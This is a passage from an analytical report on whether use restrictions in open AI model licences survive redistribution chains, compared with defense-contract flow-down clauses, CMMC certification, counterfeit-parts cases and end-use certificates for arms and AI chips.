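In practice, some links are less reliable than others, and the least reliable one limits how often a restriction survives the whole chain. If a restriction survives fine-tuning 85% of the time and the step into an application 4.2% of the time, it survives both in about 3.6% of cases. Even if everyone who fine-tunes models passed the restriction on, this would rise only to 4.2%. The two rates come from different samples, so the combined figure is only a rough illustration. Most chains of models are also short. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that 7% of downloads go to models at least two derivations away from the original, although applications and their customers add further links.

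Assuming that mistakes are independent is optimistic when many users depend on the same intermediary. If nine of ten intermediaries pass the restriction on, *p* is 0.9 when counted by intermediary. But if the tenth is a hub that serves 9,000 of 10,000 users, only 1,000 users receive the restriction. Even if the hub is no more careless than the other intermediaries, a single mistake there removes the restriction for all 9,000 users, whereas independent mistakes would be spread across small groups.

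In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt and colleagues found this concentration among datasets with no declared licence whose models nevertheless acquired a definite one. The top 10% of those datasets accounted for 89.5% of such cases. One of them, the image collection ImageNet-1K, was used in 243 models and, through them, 1,709 applications. These cases involved missing permissions, not lost use restrictions, but a popular fine-tuned model with the wrong licence tag would spread its error in the same way.

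Dependence can also help, because careful companies may prefer to deal with other careful companies, and then some chains will do better than *p*ⁿ predicts. A hub that starts attaching the right licence also fixes the problem for everyone below it, so a developer with little time should probably check the most popular derivatives of its model first.

### Llama in Chinese military research

In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence they had built on Meta's Llama. Two of their three institutions belong to the Chinese army's leading research academy, according to a Reuters report carried in Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). The researchers fine-tuned a version with 13 billion parameters on about 100,000 military dialogue records, and they hoped to use later versions for strategic planning and command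 decisions. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and the paper did not specify whether the army had put it into service.

Meta's terms prohibited using Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, called the licence restrictions "paper tigers". Cheung found that researchers at AVIC, a large Chinese defence conglomerate, had used Llama 2 in simulations of radar jamming, and that others at the weapons maker NORINCO were exploring its use for simulated battlefield forces.

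A lost licence file probably contributed little to this, because the researchers named Llama as their starting point and Meta's terms were public. Which terms applied is not certain, since Cheung describes the base model as Llama 2 but cites the paper that introduced the original Llama, which Meta released for research and non-commercial use. Military work would have been hard to reconcile with either set of terms.

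Meta told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorised and contrary to our acceptable use policy". A spokesperson also played down the importance of a "single, and outdated" model, given how heavily China was investing in AI. Meta could do little to enforce the policy. It could declare the licence terminated, but the downloaded files would keep working. A lawsuit against a foreign military institute would face practical obstacles, as well as doubts about whether a court would enforce the clause. If Meta refused downloads to known military researchers, they could get a copy from someone else.

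Days after the Reuters report, Meta announced its support for American national security uses of Llama. Fortune (2024) noted that this conflicted with the licence's military ban. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes the announcement as a policy change favouring US government agencies. Llama 4 still has a usage policy, and Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* now invites those whose plans the Llama terms prohibit, including government agencies and their partners, to send a detailed request. But Meta's newer open model, Muse Glimmer, carries the Apache licence, so a military laboratory can build on it without breaking any use restriction in the licence.

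### Do large firms comply anyway?

Defenders of use restrictions can reply that a foreign army is the hardest case, and that a restriction obeyed only by large companies with legal departments would still cover much commercial use.

Meta's change of policy is modest evidence for this view. If American agencies and their contractors had been willing to ignore the military ban, Meta would have had less reason to exempt them. The ban may have held back the US government more than it held back the researchers behind ChatBIT. But Meta may also have changed its policy to repair its image after the Reuters report.

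Companies also seem to take more care over licences than individuals do. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, studied 12,180 GitHub projects and the 3,988 models they rely on. Individual developers left out the licence more often than companies did (902 cases against 339), and companies more often used licences written specifically for AI. The team reported 60 licence conflicts to developers, who had confirmed only 11 and fixed eight by the time of writing. Six of the confirmed conflicts involved AI-specific licences such as Llama 2's.

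Other evidence suggests that large firms are less careful about licences. In the permissive-washing audit, Jewitt and colleagues found that only seven of 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent organisations had both the licence text and a copyright notice. This finding concerns what these organisations publish, and a company might be careless about licensing its own files but strict about obeying other people's licences. However, large developers trained on Books3 despite having legal departments. According to Jewitt and colleagues, that dataset contained 196,640 books from a pirate library and circulated under an MIT label, and the models trained on it included Llama and Claude. AVIC is also a large firm, but it has little reason to fear legal action from Meta.

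None of these studies observed whether companies comply with the restrictions when they use models internally. A company that Meta could sue, or that wants to stay on good terms with its suppliers, would plausibly try to comply, but it can comply only with restrictions it knows about. If its lawyers see an Apache license tag on a model derived from Llama, they may approve a use that Meta forbids.

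### Tools for tracking licences

Better labels would help those lawyers. Software companies use scanners that list every component of a program and flag conflicting licences, but they track ordinary code packages. Jewitt and colleagues report that, as of July 2026, no tool could automatically trace licences from a dataset on Hugging Face through a model to an application on GitHub.

Researchers have built prototypes that do parts of this work. LicenseRec, which came out of the license-drift study, compares the licences of linked projects and suggests a compatible one. It found a suitable replacement licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications, so developers could resolve most of them without switching models. Wang and colleagues built LiAgent, which uses language models to read licence texts and identify what each permits, requires and forbids. It scored 87% on a measure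 that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes a way to fill in missing information about a model, and its rules flag suspicious sequences such as a non-commercial licence followed by a commercial one.

Meta's method takes less effort. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) summarises the licence as requiring anyone who distributes a model built with Llama 4 or trained on its outputs to put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name, and requiring products to display "Built with Llama". This makes derivatives that follow the rule easy to find by searching for the name, but does nothing about developers who leave it out.

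Tracking how people use a model is much harder than tracking its licence. McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking use "severely lacking". A code scanner can detect that a company's software contains StarCoder, but usually not whether the company is using it to spy on employees. McDuff and colleagues suggest public channels for reporting violations, fingerprints that identify a model, and watermarks, which are statistical patterns hidden in its output. Fine-tuning and merging can damage a watermark, and *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* describes an attempt to make one that survives both. The researchers caution that detectors produce false positives and that there may be modifications they did not test.

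A durable watermark could show that a suspicious text came from a particular model, even if somebody had stripped the licence and renamed the model. But an investigator would first need to obtain the text. That is feasible for spam or fake reviews, which are public, and much less so for intelligence summaries that never leave a military network.

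## How defense subcontractors comply with obligations passed down to them

US defense contractors face much stronger flow-down obligations than AI licences impose, because federal regulation prescribes the clause's wording and requires contractors to pass it on. If flow-down obligations can work across a long chain of contracts, they should work in defense contracting.

The best-documented example is a cybersecurity clause, 252.204-7012, in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Defense Department's addition to the government-wide Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The clause protects sensitive information that isn't classified, such as engineering drawings of a weapon. Most of this information is called controlled unclassified information (CUI). The department has required the clause since October 2016, except in contracts that only buy off-the-shelf products.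 A simpler FAR clause, which also flows down to subcontractors, sets 15 basic security requirements for companies that hold less sensitive contract information.

### The clause step by step

Suppose a prime contractor building a missile hires a machine shop to make the fins. The prime must first secure its own computer systems by meeting the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. These include multifactor authentication, prompt repair of known vulnerabilities and physical protection of equipment. According to *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, a summary by ND-ISAC, an industry group that shares information on cyber threats, contractors must follow Revision 2 of the standard even if a newer version exists when the Defense Department asks for bids. Otherwise, two companies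 working from the same drawings could have to meet different versions of the standard.

The prime then decides whether the machine shop needs the clause. ND-ISAC's *DFARS Clause 252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* explains that the prime must include it in subcontracts that involve protected information or "operationally critical support". The department clarified in the Federal Register (2016) that the clause flows down only when the subcontractor needs the information to do its work. If the prime is unsure, it may ask the contracting officer, who manages the contract. A shop that receives detailed drawings of the fin therefore gets the clause, while a supplier of ordinary bolts does not. If the shop sends the drawings to a coating company, it must include the clause in that order too. A prime can also reduce the number of subcontractors that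 need the clause by removing sensitive details from the drawings before sharing them.

If hackers break into the coating company's network, the company reports directly to the department within 72 hours. It also hands over any malicious software it has isolated and, on request, copies of the affected drives. It need only give the machine shop the number the department assigns to the report. The shop passes that number to the prime, which has no right under the clause to details of the incident. A subcontractor that wants to depart from one of the 110 requirements also applies to the contracting officer and notifies the company above it.

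Despite these direct reports, the department has no contract, and therefore no privity, with the shop or the coating company. It buys a finished missile from one firm, the prime contractor, which chooses its own suppliers and is responsible for their work. If the department contracted with every supplier, it would have to coordinate them all and bear the cost when one delivered late. But without privity, when the coating company ignores the clause, the department has to put pressure on the prime, which can then press the shop, which can press the coating company. Anti-fraud law lets the government act more directly against a subcontractor, but only for false claims and not for an ordinary breach.

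An obligation may also fail to reach a subcontractor because the prime forgot to include the clause. Since a 1963 decision, *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States*, courts have been able to read certain mandatory clauses into a government contract that omits them, but they have generally not done the same for subcontracts. A coating company whose order lacks the clause is therefore in much the same position as Company C, which received a model without its licence and promised nothing to anyone.

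### What auditors found under self-attestation

For years, companies bidding for contracts attested that they met the 110 requirements or would meet them, and the department's contracting officials rarely checked.

For its *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), the DoD Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with department contracts worth at least $1 million. It could assess only nine, because the other 17 had expired contracts, held no controlled unclassified information (CUI) or kept it on government systems. It found deficiencies at all nine, including weak passwords, known vulnerabilities left open and failures to protect CUI on removable drives. It also revisited a tenth contractor from an earlier audit.

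The auditors were equally critical of the contracting offices, which had no process for verifying a contractor's security before or after the award. The offices did not always know which contracts involved CUI, and they had no process for marking the documents that contained it. This undermines the flow-down at its first step, because a prime that receives an unmarked drawing may not realise that it has to include the clause in its subcontract with the machine shop. Seven years later, contractors were still complaining about inconsistent marking.

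Contractors and agencies did not always act on problems they knew about, either. The same audit describes classified information that spilled into a contractor's commercial cloud and a webmail server. Neither the contractor nor the responsible defense agency acted promptly, and the information stayed there unprotected for almost two years.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) brings together five audits of 29 contractors from 2018 to 2023. One audit, on AI data and technology, assessed two of the contractors. Auditors found in four of the five audits that contractors did not enforce multifactor authentication or strong passwords, and in four that contractors had not identified or fixed vulnerabilities in time. The auditors made 116 recommendations to contracting officials to correct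 these weaknesses. As of October 2023, 24 recommendations on the oversight of contractors remained open, some after four years.

These audits can't establish a failure rate for the whole industry. The 2019 sample was not a statistical one, and the auditors tested the requirements they considered most critical, so a contractor could fail while meeting most of the 110 requirements. But if half of all contractors had fully met the tested requirements, nine chosen at random would all fail only about once in 500 tries. If contractors generally complied, the sample must have been very unrepresentative, either by chance or because of how it was selected.

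The inspector general also helped the Justice Department investigate five contractors for possible fraud over their security claims. All five had failed to find or fix vulnerabilities in time. These cases are weaker evidence about contractors in general, since investigators already suspected these companies.

None of this evidence measures compliance in the lower tiers well. The 2019 sample consisted of companies that contracted directly with the department, so it would not have included the coating company in the example. That company probably has fewer security staff than a prime and hears from the department less often, so it is unlikely to comply better.

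In late 2020 the department began requiring contractors to score themselves against the standard and post the result in a government database, the Supplier Performance Risk System. A perfect score is 110, and a company subtracts one, three or five points for most unmet requirements, which can take the total as low as −203. The rule also barred a prime contractor from giving protected work to a subcontractor that had not assessed itself. However, the DoD Office of Inspector General pointed out in its 2022 audit of academic and research contractors that the rule did not apply to existing contracts, so security problems there could go undetected.

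A required score makes a false promise more specific and easier to prosecute, but the company still assesses itself. The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits the program's private assessors, told the department in a submission that its own self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment it later paid for and the government assessment that followed. It blamed a conflict of interest, since staff who report a security gap to management may be reporting their own poor performance. The Cyber AB has an interest in promoting outside assessment, but the admission reflects badly on it and its explanation is plausible.

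The government inspects far more often when the information is classified. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Industrial Security* (2026) that the responsible defense agency conducted more than 4,600 security reviews in fiscal year 2025 and documented over 800 security violations at contractor facilities. At that rate, the agency would conduct about 20,000 reviews in the time the inspector general's five audits of CUI took to cover 29 contractors. The department could therefore run a large inspection program, at least for a smaller group of companies, but it had not built a comparable one for CUI.

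### Certification as a condition of award

The 2019 audit led the department to create the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) the following year. CMMC adds few security requirements for most companies. It mainly requires a company to show compliance before it can win a contract and, for more sensitive work, to have someone outside the company confirm it. The department simplified the program after small businesses objected to its cost and complexity. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the resulting three levels.

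| Level | Information | Security requirements | Planned check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | Self-assessment every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | Self-assessment every three years, or an accredited outside assessor if the CUI is defense-related |
| 3 | Critical CUI | 110 plus 24 more | Government assessors every three years |

Companies at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply. The level requirements extend to subcontractors, so before awarding a subcontract, a prime contractor must confirm that the subcontractor has the status required for the information it will handle.

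The department planned to introduce CMMC over three years. Phase 1 began on November 10, 2025, and relied mainly on self-assessment. Phase 2 would have generally required outside certification for defense-related CUI from November 10, 2026. Government assessments for the most sensitive contracts were to follow in November 2027, and full implementation a year later.

On July 13, 2026, the Department of War suspended Phase 2 of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed prohibitive costs for small businesses and said there were too few assessors to meet the November deadline (*War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, 2026). GAO had warned in March that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. The suspension also covers Phases 3 and 4, according to the law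 firm Jenner & Block's note *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*.

By August 2026, about 2,000 companies had obtained Level 2 certificates from outside assessors, according to the Cyber AB. *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026) put the number expected to need one at roughly 80,000, so about 2.5% of those companies were certified. If all 80,000 had to renew every three years, each of the 110 or so assessment organisations would have to complete about 240 assessments a year, or nearly one every working day. The Cyber AB argued that capacity was growing fast enough to meet demand by the end of 2028. The number of certified assessors had risen from 633 in December 2025 to over 1,100.

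The dispute over CMMC's cost is partly about security work that companies were already required to do. *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) cites department estimates of about $105,000 for an outside assessment and $148,200 for a small business to bring its systems up to the standard in the first year. Only the assessment is a cost of certification. Companies that handled CUI under the clause already had to meet the standard, and one that had truthfully attested to full compliance would have paid most of the second amount before CMMC existed. Companies' shock at the bill suggests that many had not done the work, although a small machine shop may also have signed without understanding what the 110 requirements involved.

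The department has since asked industry what should replace Phase 2. In September, SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that the department had received over 1,100 responses, more than half of which supported the pause. Davies also objected that the program focused too much on assessments at a single point in time. This criticism is fair because the certificate lasts three years, and a company can pass and then connect an insecure system the next month. In late October, a task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

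As of December 2026, most companies that handle CUI are back to assessing themselves. They must still meet the 110 requirements, post their scores and have a senior official affirm compliance every year. The department says it will also conduct some assessments itself. Fuentes and colleagues warn contractors that the suspension increases their legal risk, because an executive who signs the affirmation no longer has an outside assessor's record to rely on.

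### Counterfeit parts in a Navy aircraft

A Senate investigation of counterfeit electronics followed failures through the whole supply chain, which cybersecurity audits rarely do. In a 2012 report, the Senate Armed Services Committee identified about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit parts in the defense supply chain during 2009 and 2010, involving more than a million parts. Investigators traced over 100 of these cases back through the companies that had sold the parts, and more than 70% led to China.

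One supply chain ended in the P-8A Poseidon, a Navy patrol aircraft built by Boeing. Boeing bought the aircraft's ice detection system from BAE Systems, which bought about 300 of the chips for it from Tandex Test Labs in California. Tandex had bought them from Abacus Technologies in Florida, and Abacus had bought them from a fourth-tier supplier, an affiliate of a company in Shenzhen. The chips were old, and somebody had apparently sanded them down and marked them as new.

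No one in the supply chain caught the chips through paperwork. In December 2009 an ice detection module failed on Boeing's flight line, and a chip that had fallen out of its socket was found loose inside. BAE examined other chips from the same batch and told Boeing in January 2010 that they were unacceptable for use. Boeing did not notify the Navy until August 2011, 20 months after the failure. BAE had found the problem quickly once it had a broken module to examine. Most of the delay was between Boeing, the prime contractor, and the Navy, who had a direct contract with each other.

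Also in 2012, GAO tested sellers at the bottom of the market by setting up a fictitious company and buying 16 military-grade parts through online trading platforms, including some with part numbers that did not exist. All 16 were bogus or suspected counterfeits.

In December 2011, Congress had already changed the rules to require contractors to set up systems for detecting counterfeits, report suspected ones and generally bear the cost of replacing them. The department later wrote these duties into a DFARS clause that flows down to subcontractors. In 2016, GAO counted 526 reports of suspected counterfeit parts in the government's shared database over fiscal years 2011 to 2015. That is far fewer than the committee's 1,800 cases in two years, but the difference is weak evidence about compliance because the committee had asked companies for records that most had never reported to the database,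 and GAO found continuing weaknesses in reporting.

### Chinese alloy in the F-35

In September 2022 the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35 fighter jets because a magnet in a turbomachine pump contained a samarium-cobalt alloy from China. US law restricts the use of such foreign metals in weapons. Honeywell supplied the turbomachine, which provides the aircraft's electrical power and cooling, to Lockheed Martin, the prime contractor. DFARS clauses require contractors to pass this restriction too on to their subcontractors.

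If the pump, magnet and alloy each came from a separate company, the breach occurred at the fourth tier below Lockheed. It was apparently discovered through a disclosure from within the supply chain, not an inspection of the aircraft. The agency that oversees defense contracts informed the F-35 program office on August 19, 2022. By then Lockheed had delivered more than 825 jets containing the alloy, according to press reports at the time, so the breach had probably lasted over a decade.

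Reuters reported in 2014 that the Pentagon had waived the rules in 2012 and 2013 so that F-35s could keep Chinese magnets in their radars. The discovery of those magnets had not led anyone to find the same kind of breach elsewhere in the aircraft.

The alloy probably went unnoticed for much longer than the P-8A's chips because the magnet worked. A loose chip in a failed module gives an engineer a reason to investigate, but a magnet with the wrong origin works like any other. To identify it, an inspector would need the paperwork of every supplier down to the alloy producer. Breaches of an AI usage policy usually resemble the magnet more than the chips, because a model that helps with forbidden surveillance is working as its user intended.

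The consequences were mild. The Pentagon said the magnet posed no safety or security risk, and in October its acquisition chief signed a waiver that let deliveries resume. Lockheed found another source of the alloy for future aircraft. Replacing the magnets in hundreds of jets would have cost far more than forgiving the breach, and a supplier deep in the supply chain of an important weapon can expect the government to weigh a future breach the same way.

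### Why visibility falls with each tier

A company generally knows the suppliers it pays and few of those further down the chain. If every company in a chain has 20 suppliers, the prime contractor deals with 20 companies directly, with 400 at the second tier and 8,000 at the third. Some suppliers also have a reason to keep their sources secret, because a prime contractor that learned who made a magnet could buy it directly and cut out the companies in between.

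Prime contractors check subcontractors' cybersecurity mostly through documents. They send questionnaires and ask for a signed statement and proof of the subcontractor's score or certificate. They cannot look up a subcontractor's record in the government database, so they have to accept the subcontractor's copy or insist on an audit. A large prime may audit a few critical suppliers, but it has little reason to pay for visits to thousands of small ones. It also usually has the right to audit only its direct subcontractors.

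Like a reseller of AI models, a defense contractor protects itself by passing on the clause, whatever happens further down the supply chain. The prime contractor and the machine shop can each have a complete file of signed statements while the department still doesn't know whether its drawings are safe.

An outside assessment reduces this problem because every tier can rely on the same check. The machine shop does not need its own security expert to judge the coating company if an accredited assessor has already done so. As a further benefit, Fuentes and colleagues cite industry reports that CMMC assessors had been uncovering export-control violations that the companies did not know about, although the assessors were not there to find them.

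### Which change moved compliance most

Requiring outside certification as a condition of award is the best candidate for getting subcontractors to comply, but the evidence is indirect. The clause had been mandatory since 2016, yet auditors kept finding the same basic failures through 2023. Companies also had to report self-assessment scores, but *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported that contractors doubted their scores even as those scores reached a record high. The prospect of losing contracts led about 2,000 companies to hire an outside assessor and pass between early 2025 and August 2026, before the department had made this a general requirement.

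Those 2,000 are probably not typical, because the best-prepared companies had the least to fear from an assessment. Some may have met all 110 requirements years earlier. Repeating the 2019 audit on certified companies would show whether their networks are more secure, but the inspector general has not done so. The cost may also drive some small suppliers out of defense work, which would raise the compliance rate without securing any more networks.

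The suspension may be a better test. Many primes wrote CMMC requirements into their subcontracts before July, and Fuentes and colleagues advise them to review whether those terms are still enforceable, necessary or appropriate. A prime that keeps the terms would require outside certification by private contract alone, as an AI developer could do with the companies that host its models. If most primes drop them, that will suggest the flow-down depended on the government's threat to withhold the contract.

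## End-use certificates and what they can prove

A buyer who signs an end-use certificate makes promises about the future, unlike a defense subcontractor attesting to the state of its own computers, which an assessor can test the same week. Researchers have traced enough failed certificates in the arms trade to show which of the buyer's promises anyone can check.

### From the first request to the file

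Suppose an American company wants to sell machine guns to a foreign army through a local dealer. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Non-transfer and use assurances*, the State Department, which licenses arms exports, will not license this sale until it receives a completed Form DSP-83. The exporter has to collect the signatures. On the form, which is reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Instructions for DSP-83* (2005), the dealer certifies that it is importing the guns for delivery to the army. The army certifies that it is the end user and promises not to resell or otherwise dispose of the guns, at home or abroad, without the department's written approval. The department can also ask the buyer's government to sign. The exporter certifies that it has not altered the form since the others signed it.

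All signatures on the U.S. Department of State's end-use certificate form must be in ink. According to the department's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions*, the exporter uploads the signed form with its licence application, and licensing officers review the two together. Records must be kept for at least five years after the licence expires. The department expects to receive about 2,947 of these forms a year.

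The DSP-83 is strict about who receives the guns and where they go, but contains little about what they may be used for. The end user's own promise does not mention their purpose. Only the foreign government's section limits their use, and only by its armed forces. Those forces may use the guns as their defense agreements or treaties with the United States provide or, if there are none, for "internal security, individual self-defense, and/or civic action", which covers most of what an army does at home.

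For civilian and dual-use goods, the equivalent is Form BIS-711, which requires more detail about purpose. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 3 to Part 748* requires the buyer to state whether it will use the goods in manufacturing, build them into a product, resell them, re-export them or do something else, which it must describe fully. The Code's *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser* requires the signer to have personal knowledge of the facts and the power to control what happens to the goods. If the buyer's plans change, it must promptly send the exporter a new statement. Otherwise, the exporter can reuse the statement in new licence applications for four years.

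The BIS-711 is required only for certain major defense equipment, although BIS can demand it in other cases, and China has a separate form. AI servers are not major defense equipment, so their sellers usually collect certificates because BIS recommends it or because their own lawyers want a record. If a shipment needs no licence, no official has to read the certificate before the goods leave.

Germany's certificate for small arms covers more than either American form. The buyer uses the German export control authorities' *End-Use Certificate* to state the weapons' purpose and location, and promises not to re-export them or transfer them within the destination country without the German economy ministry's written approval. A state buyer also agrees to inspections at any time. If the new weapons replace old ones, it promises to destroy the old ones and invite German officials to watch.

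*Council Decision (CFSP) 2021/38* (2021) sets minimum contents for end-use certificates across the EU. Member states must keep records of the certificates and tell each other about forgeries. They check signatures when they consider it necessary, and must refuse the licence if they cannot verify that a certificate is authentic. The decision also treats a company that resells weapons on its local market as the end user, so the company signs the certificate and its customers need not sign anything.

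Before shipment, officials need to check both that an end-use certificate is genuine (authentication) and that its contents are true (verification), according to Domit, Stohl and colleagues (2025) in *The Arms Trade Treaty*. An embassy can often authenticate a certificate by contacting the ministry named on it. Sweden made forgery harder by printing its own certificates on banknote paper and having the signed copies returned through its embassies, according to Bromley and Griffiths (2010) in *End-User Certificates*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Verification takes more work, and it is unclear how much of it governments do. The Small Arms Survey's *Who's Buying?* (2008) reviewed the ten leading exporters of small arms and found that their governments did not indicate whether they systematically verified the documents before export.

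### What the signature does in law

A certificate's main legal effect comes after shipment, if the goods turn up in the wrong place; it rarely stops a shipment by itself. A buyer who signs a BIS-711 acknowledges that a false statement may lead to a fine, imprisonment or exclusion from trade in American goods. The form gives a prosecutor a specific claim, a date and a name, so they don't have to reconstruct what the buyer told the seller from emails and phone calls. An American court may never get hold of a signer in another country, but a buyer who needs more American equipment still has reason to fear exclusion.

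The certificate also affects the exporter, because US rules forbid a company to proceed with a sale when it has "knowledge" that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of a violation, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Companies also may not "self-blind", or avoid learning inconvenient facts to claim ignorance.

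An honest exporter can use a certificate to show that it asked the right questions and had no reason to doubt the answers. But suppose a buyer certifies that it will install 1,000 AI servers at an address that is actually a mail centre. If the exporter ships them, prosecutors can use the certificate to prove that the exporter had the address and could have looked it up.

### Red flags for AI chips

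In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which lists 11 red flags for sellers of advanced chips and servers. Most concern identity or location. A customer may have bought no advanced chips before October 2022, when the US controls began, or may refuse to disclose where its parent company is headquartered. It may have almost no presence online, or share an address with a company under sanctions. A large order may be going to somebody's home. A data centre may be unable to confirm that it has enough electricity, cooling and floor space for the machines.

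The electricity test is useful because it is hard to fake. A server with eight advanced chips can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 1,000 such servers need roughly 10 megawatts before any cooling. A warehouse with an ordinary office connection cannot run them, even if its owner has signed an end-use certificate. Other red flags will apply to many honest companies. For example, no data centre business founded since late 2022 has a history of buying chips before then, and the industry has grown enormously since. Such a red flag is a reason to ask more questions, but a seller who refused every customer it applied to would lose a lot of legitimate business.

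BIS also suggests what a seller should put in its certificate. The customer should name the end user, the installation address and the location of each parent company's headquarters. It should also attest that it will follow US export rules and "flow-down" those rules to its own customers. This resembles the flow-down obligation in Google's older Gemma terms, but it is backed by a regulator. These items are suggestions, but BIS adds that a customer's unwillingness to attest may itself be a red flag, so a cautious seller will probably ask for them all. For data centres, BIS recommends that suppliers visit the site or hire an independent auditor to confirm what the operator has attested.

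Some of this became compulsory in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires chip exporters and data centres, among others, to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership from China and other restricted countries. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and meets reporting requirements.

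Ownership remains the hardest part of a customer's identity to deal with. A separate rule would extend the restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) delays it until January 10, 2027. Until then, a seller who discovers that its customer is an affiliate of a blacklisted company has reason to be suspicious but is not necessarily barred from making the sale.

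### Four ways a certificate fails

In 2019, Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons recovered in war zones, analysed 75 end-use documents connected to diverted arms or ammunition. Domit and colleagues report that only 35 clearly named the exporting company and only 14 gave its full address. Nearly half of the certificates had no unique reference number. Almost all the documents contained a promise not to re-export, in 19 different wordings. Because the sample includes only transfers that went wrong, it cannot show how often certificates work. It does show that licensing officials accepted very poor paperwork and that the promise not to re-export did not prevent diversion in these cases.

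The simplest failure is forgery. In 2006, UN investigators obtained a certificate in the name of Burkina Faso's security ministry for 450,000 rounds of ammunition and 200 rockets. The forger had reused the reference number of a genuine certificate from the same day in June 2005. Burkina Faso later confirmed that the document was false, and the investigators never identified the real buyer.

Much less careful forgeries have also succeeded. Small Arms Survey describes weapons meant for Croatia that a Polish official approved for sale to the "People's Democratic Republic of Yemen" two years after that country had ceased to exist.

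A trafficker can also buy a genuine certificate from a corrupt official. In 2003 somebody paid $200 for one on the letterhead of Rwanda's defence ministry, with an authorised signature and blank spaces for the date, supplier and goods. A similar document from Chad cost $2,000. Small Arms Survey calls the Rwandan episode "pseudo-illicit trafficking", so it is better evidence that such certificates were for sale than that this one put weapons into the wrong hands. Officials who sell certificates this cheaply will not vouch for them if a foreign licensing office calls. For a much higher fee, sometimes a percentage of the deal, a few will confirm that the sale is legitimate.

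Other certificates name a real end user who later gives the goods away. In 2003 the Swiss company RUAG shipped 225,162 hand grenades to the armed forces of the United Arab Emirates, which had signed a promise not to re-export them. The figure comes from the Swiss economic affairs secretariat's statement *Federal Council acknowledges inquiries concerning Swiss hand grenades allegedly used in Syria*. According to the Swiss government's *Swiss hand grenades in Syria* (2012), the Emirates gave some to Jordan in 2004 to help it fight terrorism, and from there they evidently reached Syria. Swiss officials learned of this only in 2012, when journalists reported a grenade in Syria.

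The promise had not clearly covered gifts. Switzerland had already closed that gap in 2006 by adding gifts and loans to its declarations. After the discovery, it also demanded the right to inspect weapons it sold to the Emirates. The Emirates assured Switzerland in writing that they had re-exported nothing else, but this assurance, like the original promise, was only the buyer's word.

Better wording in a certificate would not always prevent diversion. On December 12, 2015, Bulgaria exported an anti-tank missile to the United States with a certificate that named the United States as the end user. Less than ten weeks later, investigators documented its launch tube in Ramadi, Iraq. Conflict Armament Research concluded that several governments, including the American one, had passed weapons to apparent Syrian opposition forces despite giving written assurances that they would not, and that Islamic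 State had then seized or otherwise obtained some of them. Such conduct can weaken the United States' position when it asks foreign buyers to honor its own nontransfer certificate, the DSP-83.

In the fourth kind of failure, the end user exists only on paper. In early 2005, Bosnian authorities received a Swiss import certificate and a private company's end-user certificate for a shipment that included 30,000 assault rifles and 59 million rounds of ammunition. Bromley and Griffiths report that 4,272 of the rifles went to Switzerland. Another 11,960 rifles and about 24 million rounds went to Iraqi government forces on the basis of Swiss certificates. The broker denied any part in the Iraqi shipments and said someone else had used the papers without his knowledge.

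The Swiss importer was a false end user, but Bromley and Griffiths do not describe it as a shell company. The broker named on the forged Burkina Faso certificate, IVH Trading, is a clearer example of a shell. It was supposedly a Ukrainian company, and its stated director was a retired air force officer whose identity somebody had apparently stolen. IVH Trading had close links to a Hungarian firm with no registered arms-brokering licence and to a Seychelles company that the local registry had struck off in 2005.

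The checks that would expose these failures differ.

| Failure | Asking the named government before shipment | Tracing the goods after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Forged certificate | Usually exposes it | Exposes it, but the goods have gone |
| Genuine certificate from an official who will not vouch for it | Usually exposes it | Exposes it, but the goods have gone |
| Genuine certificate from an official who will vouch for it | Fails, because the official confirms the lie | Can expose it |
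| Real end user who later transfers the goods | Fails, because the transfer has not happened yet | Can expose it, sometimes years later |
| End user only on paper | May fail if the import papers are genuine | Can expose it |

### Identity, place and purpose

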